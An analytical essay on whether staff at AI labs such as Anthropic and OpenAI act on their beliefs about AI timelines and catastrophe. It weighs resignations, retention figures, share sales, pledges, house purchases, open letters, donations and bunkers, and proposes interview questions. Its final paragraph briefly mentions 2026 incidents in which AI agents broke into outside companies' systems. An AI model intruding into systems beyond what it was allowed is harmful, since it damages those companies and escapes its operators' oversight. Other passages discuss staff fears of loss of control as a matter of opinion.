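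Mills could hardly have written the story without anonymous sources. An employee who discusses an unreleased model under their own name risks losing their job and any unvested shares. It would also be strange for employees to invent such fears to raise the value of their shares, since they gain nothing from bad publicity. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* cites Yahoo Finance's report that Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time in premarket trading on the day the story appeared.

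But anonymity also keeps readers from knowing how many employees Mills spoke to. Some of the sources were outside the companies, so far fewer than two dozen may have been current employees. Readers also can't tell whether a source works on safety or in sales, or what that person predicted a year ago. When sources say that many of their colleagues are afraid, they are giving an impression, since nobody has counted. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that the American people deserve to hear from these employees directly.

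Field refers to participants by number, which is a reasonable compromise. Readers can see that the person who talked about planning is a current lab scientist and compare that remark with the person's others, without learning who it is.

Even this approach works less well for life plans than for opinions, because life plans make people easier to identify. Hundreds of lab staff might think AGI will arrive by 2028, but colleagues would immediately recognise one who had sold a house in Oakland and moved to Portugal with three children. Field promised to generalise any details that could indirectly identify participants. If a participant had described such a move, readers might have seen only a vague reference to a personal decision, or nothing at all.

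Lab employees who fear a particular model could change their plans in different ways, or not at all. Suppose an engineer thinks her company's newest model is too dangerous to release. If the company agrees and holds it back, other businesses will have to keep using weaker models, and her husband's job as an accountant may last longer than she had expected. She would then have a reason to keep paying into his pension. If she thinks the company will release the model anyway, or lose control of it internally, she has more reason to fear a catastrophe. Or she might change nothing at home and push for a delay at work. Mills's sources told a reporter about their fears, but we don't know whether they did anything else in response.

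IBTimes UK mentions Andrew Curran, an AI commentator who wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the labs began to shift in June 2026. That is one man's impression, but if he is right, lab staff had about five months to act on it before the Axios story appeared. They could have stopped paying into a 401(k) within weeks, but few people would have sold a home in that time because of a new worry, and decisions about children usually take longer.

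The main groups of interviews compare as follows:

| Interviewer | When | People interviewed | Current lab staff | Who knew their names | Questions about their own plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLean | March 2023 to February 2024 | 17 | Not given | Readers, in many cases | None |
| Field and colleagues | August and September 2025 | 25 | 7 | The researchers | None |
| Anthropic | August 2025 | 53 | 53 | Their employer | Future roles and adapting at work |
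| Mills | 2026 | More than two dozen | Not given | The reporter | None reported |

### Questions that would link expectation to action

Finding out whether lab staff have changed their plans would take more than a handful of interviews. If 5% of staff had made a major change because of AI, an interviewer who spoke to seven of them would have only a 30% chance of meeting at least one who had. With 53 interviews, the chance would be 93%. If none of the 53 had made such a change, the share of similar staff who had would probably be below 6%. The interviewer should come from outside the company, so that staff don't have to tell their employer that they plan to leave.

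The interview should ask about decisions before AI, opening with "What big decisions have you made in the past two years about work, study, saving, housing or family?" rather than a question about superintelligence. After 40 minutes on the intelligence explosion, many people would start to think AI had influenced choices they had made for ordinary reasons.

For each decision, the interviewer needs to know when the person made it and what they expected from AI at that time. Payroll records can confirm when someone stopped contributing to a 401(k), and old messages may show what they thought about AI that month. Researchers' memories of their past forecasts are much less reliable, especially now that many researchers have become more worried.

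The interviewer should ask researchers for the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do their job. These forecasts are more useful than a date for AGI because they concern the researchers' own lives. The interviewer should then ask whether they think they would have an income afterwards, whether their savings would still be worth anything, and whether they would be alive. Without those answers, the interviewer can't tell whether saving less, or more, fits what they believe.

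To find out whether AI influenced a decision, the interviewer could ask, "What would you have done if you had been certain AI wouldn't improve for another 30 years?" People may not know, but some will admit they would have bought the same house or left the same job. It would also help to ask how much money they expect from their shares and what their partner wanted, and to put the same questions to well-paid engineers in another industry.

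Finally, the interviewer should ask what people have left unchanged, and what they would do differently if they expected to lose their job to AI five years sooner. If someone can immediately name their next change, such as putting off a house purchase, they have probably been using the forecast to make decisions. A person who has never considered the question may still believe the forecast, but it probably has little influence on how they live.

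## What staff do with their jobs, shares and money

Outsiders can learn some of what lab staff do without interviewing them, because resignations, share sales and political donations often become public. But outsiders can rarely tell from this information why someone acted.

### Two resignations

When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, he put most of his family's wealth at risk. Before joining the company in 2022, he predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. By the time he left, he thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2027, and his P(doom), the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity, was 70%, according to a New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished.

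OpenAI's exit paperwork required departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, which put about $1.7 million of his vested equity at risk. He estimated, in an online discussion that simeon_c started, that this was about 85% of his family's net worth.

His own figures don't support the idea that he could give up the shares easily because he expected money to become useless. If money would be useful to him only without a catastrophe, a 70% P(doom) still leaves the shares with an expected value of $510,000. He probably expected to lose more than that, since he might also have sold some before any catastrophe.

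He said he refused because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company. A short timeline makes that freedom more valuable, because the agreement would have silenced him during the years he thought mattered most. But while the refusal is strong evidence that he was worried, it is weaker evidence of when he expected AGI, because someone who expected it in 2050 might also have refused, on principle or out of anger.

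He probably lost much less than he expected. In May 2024, after Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed (VCPost, *OpenAI Revokes Decision to Not Pay Former Employees*, 2024). He would then have lost only his salary and any unvested shares. The reversal doesn't weaken the evidence, because he had already made his decision and was writing about "the equity I gave up".

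Some of his colleagues also left, either before or after him. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left within several months. That is much faster than the turnover at OpenAI as a whole, which seems to lose about a fifth of its staff in a year.

Sherwood News explains the 2024 resignations at OpenAI more simply, saying the staff were "millionaires with willing buyers of their shares". It estimates that the average employee earned between $400,000 and $2 million in shares in the first half of that year. But wealth made it easier for everyone to leave, so it doesn't explain why the safety staff left so much faster. Disputes with management explain this better. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a team working on the risks of powerful AI, said when he left that safety had "taken a back seat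 to shiny products". Someone could object to that whether or not they expected very capable AI soon.

The timing of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 makes it better evidence of when he expected very capable AI to arrive. He left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. On an ordinary four-year schedule, an eighth of his grant would have vested in November. If the grant was worth $2 million, waiting until then would have earned him $250,000.

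That wait matters more on a short timeline. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. That was about 16 months away, so waiting two months would have used up an eighth of the time he thought might be left. Someone who feared this would happen in 2040 would have had little reason to hurry.

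He also had a reason to leave early that doesn't depend on his timeline. People may have taken his warning more seriously because he had no shares in Anthropic, and he told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He could probably afford to leave without shares, since he still has equity in OpenAI. But his warning covered OpenAI too, and the slowdown he wants could make that equity less valuable.

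His actions before and after leaving fit his explanation. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and he thought its safety work was sincere. He said he was leaving the industry altogether (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to protesters outside its headquarters.

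The same resignation would have cost him less at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that the company had cut the wait for a new employee's first shares from twelve months to six, and then abolished it in December 2025. Recruits would press for changes like this if they doubted that money would matter in four years, but also if they had several job offers. OpenAI said it wanted new employees to take more risks.

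Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and stayed at the company. Hubinger added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", that is, to make such a system behave as intended. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* describes a wave of support for Coxon from employees at several AI companies.

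In his resignation posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, Coxon tried to explain why people with his fears keep building AI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't deeply absorbed the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understand the risks well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first. If he is right about Anthropic, staff there stay or leave depending on whether they think their work helps, so we can't estimate how many expect a catastrophe by counting resignations.

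### How many people leave

The venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there after two years, the highest share at any major lab. Fortune (2025) describes the staff counted as people hired over the last two years, while TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says they joined between 2021 and early 2023. The second description makes more sense, because someone hired less than two years ago can't have stayed two years.

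A newer analysis by the data company Zeki covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports how many people each lab hires for every one who leaves:

| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied share leaving per year | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
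| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

The last column depends heavily on how fast a lab is growing. If a lab grows by a fraction g in a year and hires R people for every one who leaves, its leavers amount to

g / (R − 1)

of the staff it started with. Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at about 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. The formula then gives 7% for Anthropic and 21% for OpenAI. Measured against average headcount during the year, these become 4% and 14%. They are rough, because the growth rates are averages over several years and the hiring ratios are for one. But they show that Anthropic's 22 to 1 reflects a hiring boom as well as loyal staff.

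Anthropic had around 3,300 employees on average in the year to September 2026. At these rates, between 4% and 11% of them would have left, or roughly 130 to 350 people. Reporter.gr describes Coxon as one of the first to leave over safety and mentions one other, the researcher who went to write poetry. Others may have left for the same reason without announcing it. Even if there were ten of them for every one who spoke publicly, those who left over safety could still be a minority of the leavers.

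Most people who leave a lab stay in the industry. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that rivals were offering a lot of cash, or shares in companies about to go public, and that morale was sinking. Some long-serving researchers had joined to do open-ended science and ended up building products for Google. Of these reasons to leave, only the shares have any obvious connection to timelines, and their appeal can be explained without it, since people wanted shares in companies about to go public long before AI.

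SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Some will have moved for the same reason as Coxon. But Anthropic's business was also growing extremely fast, so we would expect many engineers to prefer it even if they never thought about safety.

### Executives who take ordinary jobs

Former chief technology officers of Instagram, Box, Adept and Workday have joined Anthropic with the title "member of the technical staff", which carries no executive rank. Kantrowitz (2026), in *A Permanent AI-Driven Underclass?*, considers whether they did so because they believe AI will soon make its owners rich and everyone else unemployable. A sensible executive who believed this would give up an impressive title to be among the owners.

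Kantrowitz thinks a simpler explanation is more likely: the technology is improving quickly, revenue is growing exponentially, and technical leaders rarely get such an opportunity. Anthropic's accounts support him, with revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint. An executive could want the job even if they expected AI to be no more than the biggest software business in history.

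The title also makes the sacrifice look larger than it is. A chief technology officer who joins a lab gives up status and a team to manage, but may receive shares worth far more than those at his old company. Four people are a tiny fraction of the technology executives who could have applied. To judge whether executives join the labs because they expect very capable AI soon, we would need to know how many turned down similar offers and what they expected from AI.

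People sometimes step down for ordinary reasons. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, an AI company she had co-founded, in the summer of 2026. She said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Days later, news broke that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps to improve its successors. Her health and the narrower role would be enough to explain the move, though she may also have wanted to be there for the decisive years, as her new job alone might suggest.

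The pay at established labs also arrives sooner. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Meta had offered researchers large awards that could become cash within months, and that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could expect their companies to go public within a year or two. An award from a young company may take much longer to pay out, if it ever does. Staff might therefore prefer established labs because they expect money to lose its value by 2030, or because they have ordinary expenses such as a mortgage.

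Fear of AI can also lead people to join a lab. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and US government adviser, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit the same week Coxon resigned. He said there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry wasn't on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Coxon, who left the industry, seems to have had similar worries about the next few years.

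### Selling shares, or keeping them

Shareholders sold about 180 million shares for $4.66 billion in Anthropic's April 2026 tender offer, according to IBTimes UK's account of the filing. The sellers included current and former employees, but the filing doesn't show what any individual sold or kept. We also can't tell whether take-up was high or low without knowing how many shares each person was allowed to sell.

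Anyone who sold in April missed a large gain, since the listing price that Anthropic assumed in October was nearly three times what they received. That doesn't necessarily mean the sellers wanted money quickly because they expected little time to spend it. In April they didn't know what the price would be in November, and an engineer with nearly all her wealth in one company would do well to sell some of it whatever her forecast.

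| What she does | If she expects extinction soon | If she expects to lose her job while capital keeps its value | If she expects nothing unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells shares | Wants to spend the money in time | Wants capital that doesn't depend on one company | Wants to spread her risk or buy something |
| Keeps shares | Doesn't care about money, or can't sell | Wants to own part of what replaces her | Expects the price to rise, or is putting off tax |
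| Buys a house with a large loan | Wants to enjoy it and expects not to repay | Expects land to stay scarce | Needs somewhere to live |

Many people who keep their shares have no choice. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that he was stressed about what would happen to his vested OpenAI shares, which he couldn't sell and which made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He suspected that most of his former colleagues don't dwell on theirs. If he is right, many staff members' shareholdings don't reflect any view about AI.

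The same applies to Anthropic's staff in the first weeks after the listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives the dates on which insiders other than the founders may sell. Up to 316 million shares became eligible on the first trading day, about 300 million more follow on the 27th day after the prospectus, and up to 1.7 billion more follow after the company's annual results. These figures are upper limits and include some outside investors' shares.

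*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. Suppose an employee held $1 million of shares at the end of that first day, and the restriction let her sell only a tenth. If she sold that tenth, the $900,000 she had to keep would have fallen to a little over $500,000 over those nine days. In late November she would still have held 90% of her shares, but she might have sold them all if she could.

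Share sales in 2027 will be more informative, but outsiders will see few of them. US rules require directors and senior officers to report their trades, but not ordinary engineers. Many staff at newly listed companies sell as soon as they can, so even heavy selling would need to be compared with sales after a listing outside AI.

### Promises to give money away

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares eventually. The pledges aren't binding and, according to Mint, have no deadline. Fulfilling them wouldn't reduce the founders' control of the company, because each founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock he or she holds at the listing and still keep a vote in the special share that controls it.

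If the founders expected money to become useless within a few years, they would have good reason to give it away now, while it could still pay for something. An open-ended pledge fits better with expecting philanthropy to matter for decades. But the founders might also wait because giving away billions of dollars well takes staff and time, and selling shares too quickly could push down the price. The pledges are therefore weak evidence of when the founders expect very capable AI, though if fulfilled, they are better evidence that the founders don't want to keep most of the money.

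Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman owns no equity in OpenAI and earned $76,001 there in 2024, but is worth about $3.1 billion through other investments. In 2024 he signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Someone who expects a normal lifespan can make that promise without changing anything this year.

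OpenAI restricted donations of employee equity for years and then allowed them at short notice, according to *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. Some people found it hard to arrange a donation in time, and some had fewer units of equity left to donate because of the delay. If few OpenAI employees donated shares before then, that would mostly reflect the company's rules.

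### Buying a house in San Francisco

House purchases are easier to trace than most private spending. San Francisco keeps public records of deeds and mortgages, so a researcher could search them for the names of lab employees. Wealthy buyers, however, often buy through a trust or a company. A purchase might seem to show that the buyer expects a long, normal future, though a very large loan might suggest the opposite.

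The arithmetic doesn't support the second interpretation. Suppose an engineer buys a $2 million house with a $400,000 deposit and a 30-year loan at 6%. She pays about $9,600 a month on the loan and $2,000 in property tax. If the world ends after three years, she will have spent about $818,000 and will never repay the remaining 96% of the loan. Renting a similar house for $7,000 a month would have cost her $252,000. If she were sure of that outcome, she would do better to rent, unless owning the house was worth more than half a million dollars to her.

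Buying a house is some evidence that the buyer isn't nearly certain of extinction within a few years. It is very little evidence against a P(doom) of 10 or 20%, since a buyer with that estimate still thinks she will probably live in the house for decades. If she fears losing her job instead, the size of the loan matters more than the purchase, and paying with money from selling shares in a tender offer would be safer.

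The timing of house purchases is also hard to interpret. Staff often become able to afford a house in the weeks after a tender offer or a listing, so a rise in purchases then would show that they had received money. We would see the same rise at a company that made payroll software.

### Letters, threats and donations

In July 2026 staff of the major AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for a mechanism to slow AI development. More than 1,100 people had signed when it came out, and the number later reached 1,386. If all the signatories worked at the five frontier labs, and those labs employ about 20,000 people, around 7% of their staff signed.

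The signatories far outnumber the staff who have spoken to reporters about their pensions, so more than a few eccentrics at the labs are worried. The share of staff who are worried is still unknown, because some worried employees may not have signed. They may have agreed with the letter but never seen it, or feared AI but thought that a slowdown would help China. If a third of worried employees signed and nobody else did, about a fifth of all staff would be worried.

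Signing probably also carried fairly little risk for staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, who were unlikely to be defying their managers. By September, both companies' public positions were close to the letter's request. Anthropic told Ghaffary that the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models, and OpenAI pointed to an essay by its chief scientist that discussed coordinating to slow development. The letter also asked for a way to slow down, and someone who expects AGI in 2045 could reasonably want to have one ready.

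By comparison, the group behind the June 2024 letter that Kokotajlo helped to organise included only nine current and former OpenAI staff. The letter asked for whistleblower protections, and several current OpenAI employees endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation. The increase from a handful to more than a thousand may mean that worry has spread, or that signing has come to feel safer.

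Lab staff have also acted together in their financial interest. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that the company's commercial prospects meant employees' equity would be worth millions of dollars. They may also have thought the board had behaved badly, or wanted to stay with their colleagues. The episode suggests that most OpenAI staff were not then too worried about AI to care about their shares, but it can't show what they expected to happen in 2027.

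Political donations cost money and appear under the donor's name. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) covers donations connected with Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who supported states' right to pass AI safety laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted Bores to lose his June primary, but the company's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to him and to groups backing him. Anthropic's staff donated in line with their executives.

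The OpenAI donations are better evidence of conviction than a signature on the letter, because these employees were opposing a powerful person at their own company. But the total could come from very few people. Federal law limits a donor to $3,500 per candidate per election but sets no limit on donations to some outside groups. A total of $350,000 could come from a hundred employees giving the maximum to a candidate, or from one rich employee giving to such a group. "Top-donating" also refers only to the people who gave most, who may differ from their colleagues.

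The donations show that some staff want regulation. A short timeline is one reason to want it soon, since a law passed in 2030 would come too late for someone who expects superintelligence in 2029. But people also support AI regulation because of fraud, job losses or harm to children, and a donor may prefer the candidate's other policies. A few thousand dollars is also a small sacrifice for someone with several million dollars in shares. A donation of half an employee's liquid savings to influence a vote in 2026 would be much more informative.

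### Bunkers

In May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4, The Atlantic's *It's a Weird Time to Be a Doomsday Prepper* examined whether people were buying shelters because they feared AI. Ron Hubbard, whose Texas company builds bunkers, couldn't recall any customer who had mentioned AI as the reason for buying. Business was good, and many of his customers worked in technology, but they were worried about nuclear war, volcanoes and meteors. J. C. Cole, who was developing farms and shelters for paying members, expected a banking crash to come before any danger from AI.

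People in technology could believe the warnings and still not build bunkers, because a bunker would be useless in the disaster that many AI safety researchers fear. Rob Bensinger of MIRI told the magazine that nothing can physically protect people from a superintelligence that wants every atom in the solar system. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky said a bunker wouldn't help even on Mars, and that nobody he considered knowledgeable about AI was preparing one. They thought the money and effort should go into stopping the technology.

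A bunker would make more sense for someone who expected AI to cause a disaster that some people could survive, such as a war or an engineered disease. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur. His reasons included an attack by AI, nuclear war and contagious viruses. The supplies would be useful in all three cases, so they don't show how likely he thought an AI attack was.

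Hubbard's customers also aren't much like lab staff. He described a typical buyer as a 60-year-old man who had sold his business for $30 million and bought a ranch. A 29-year-old engineer with most of her money in shares she can't sell would struggle to afford one of his more expensive shelters, even if she wanted it. His evidence also predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, so we can't tell from it whether demand for shelters has changed since then.
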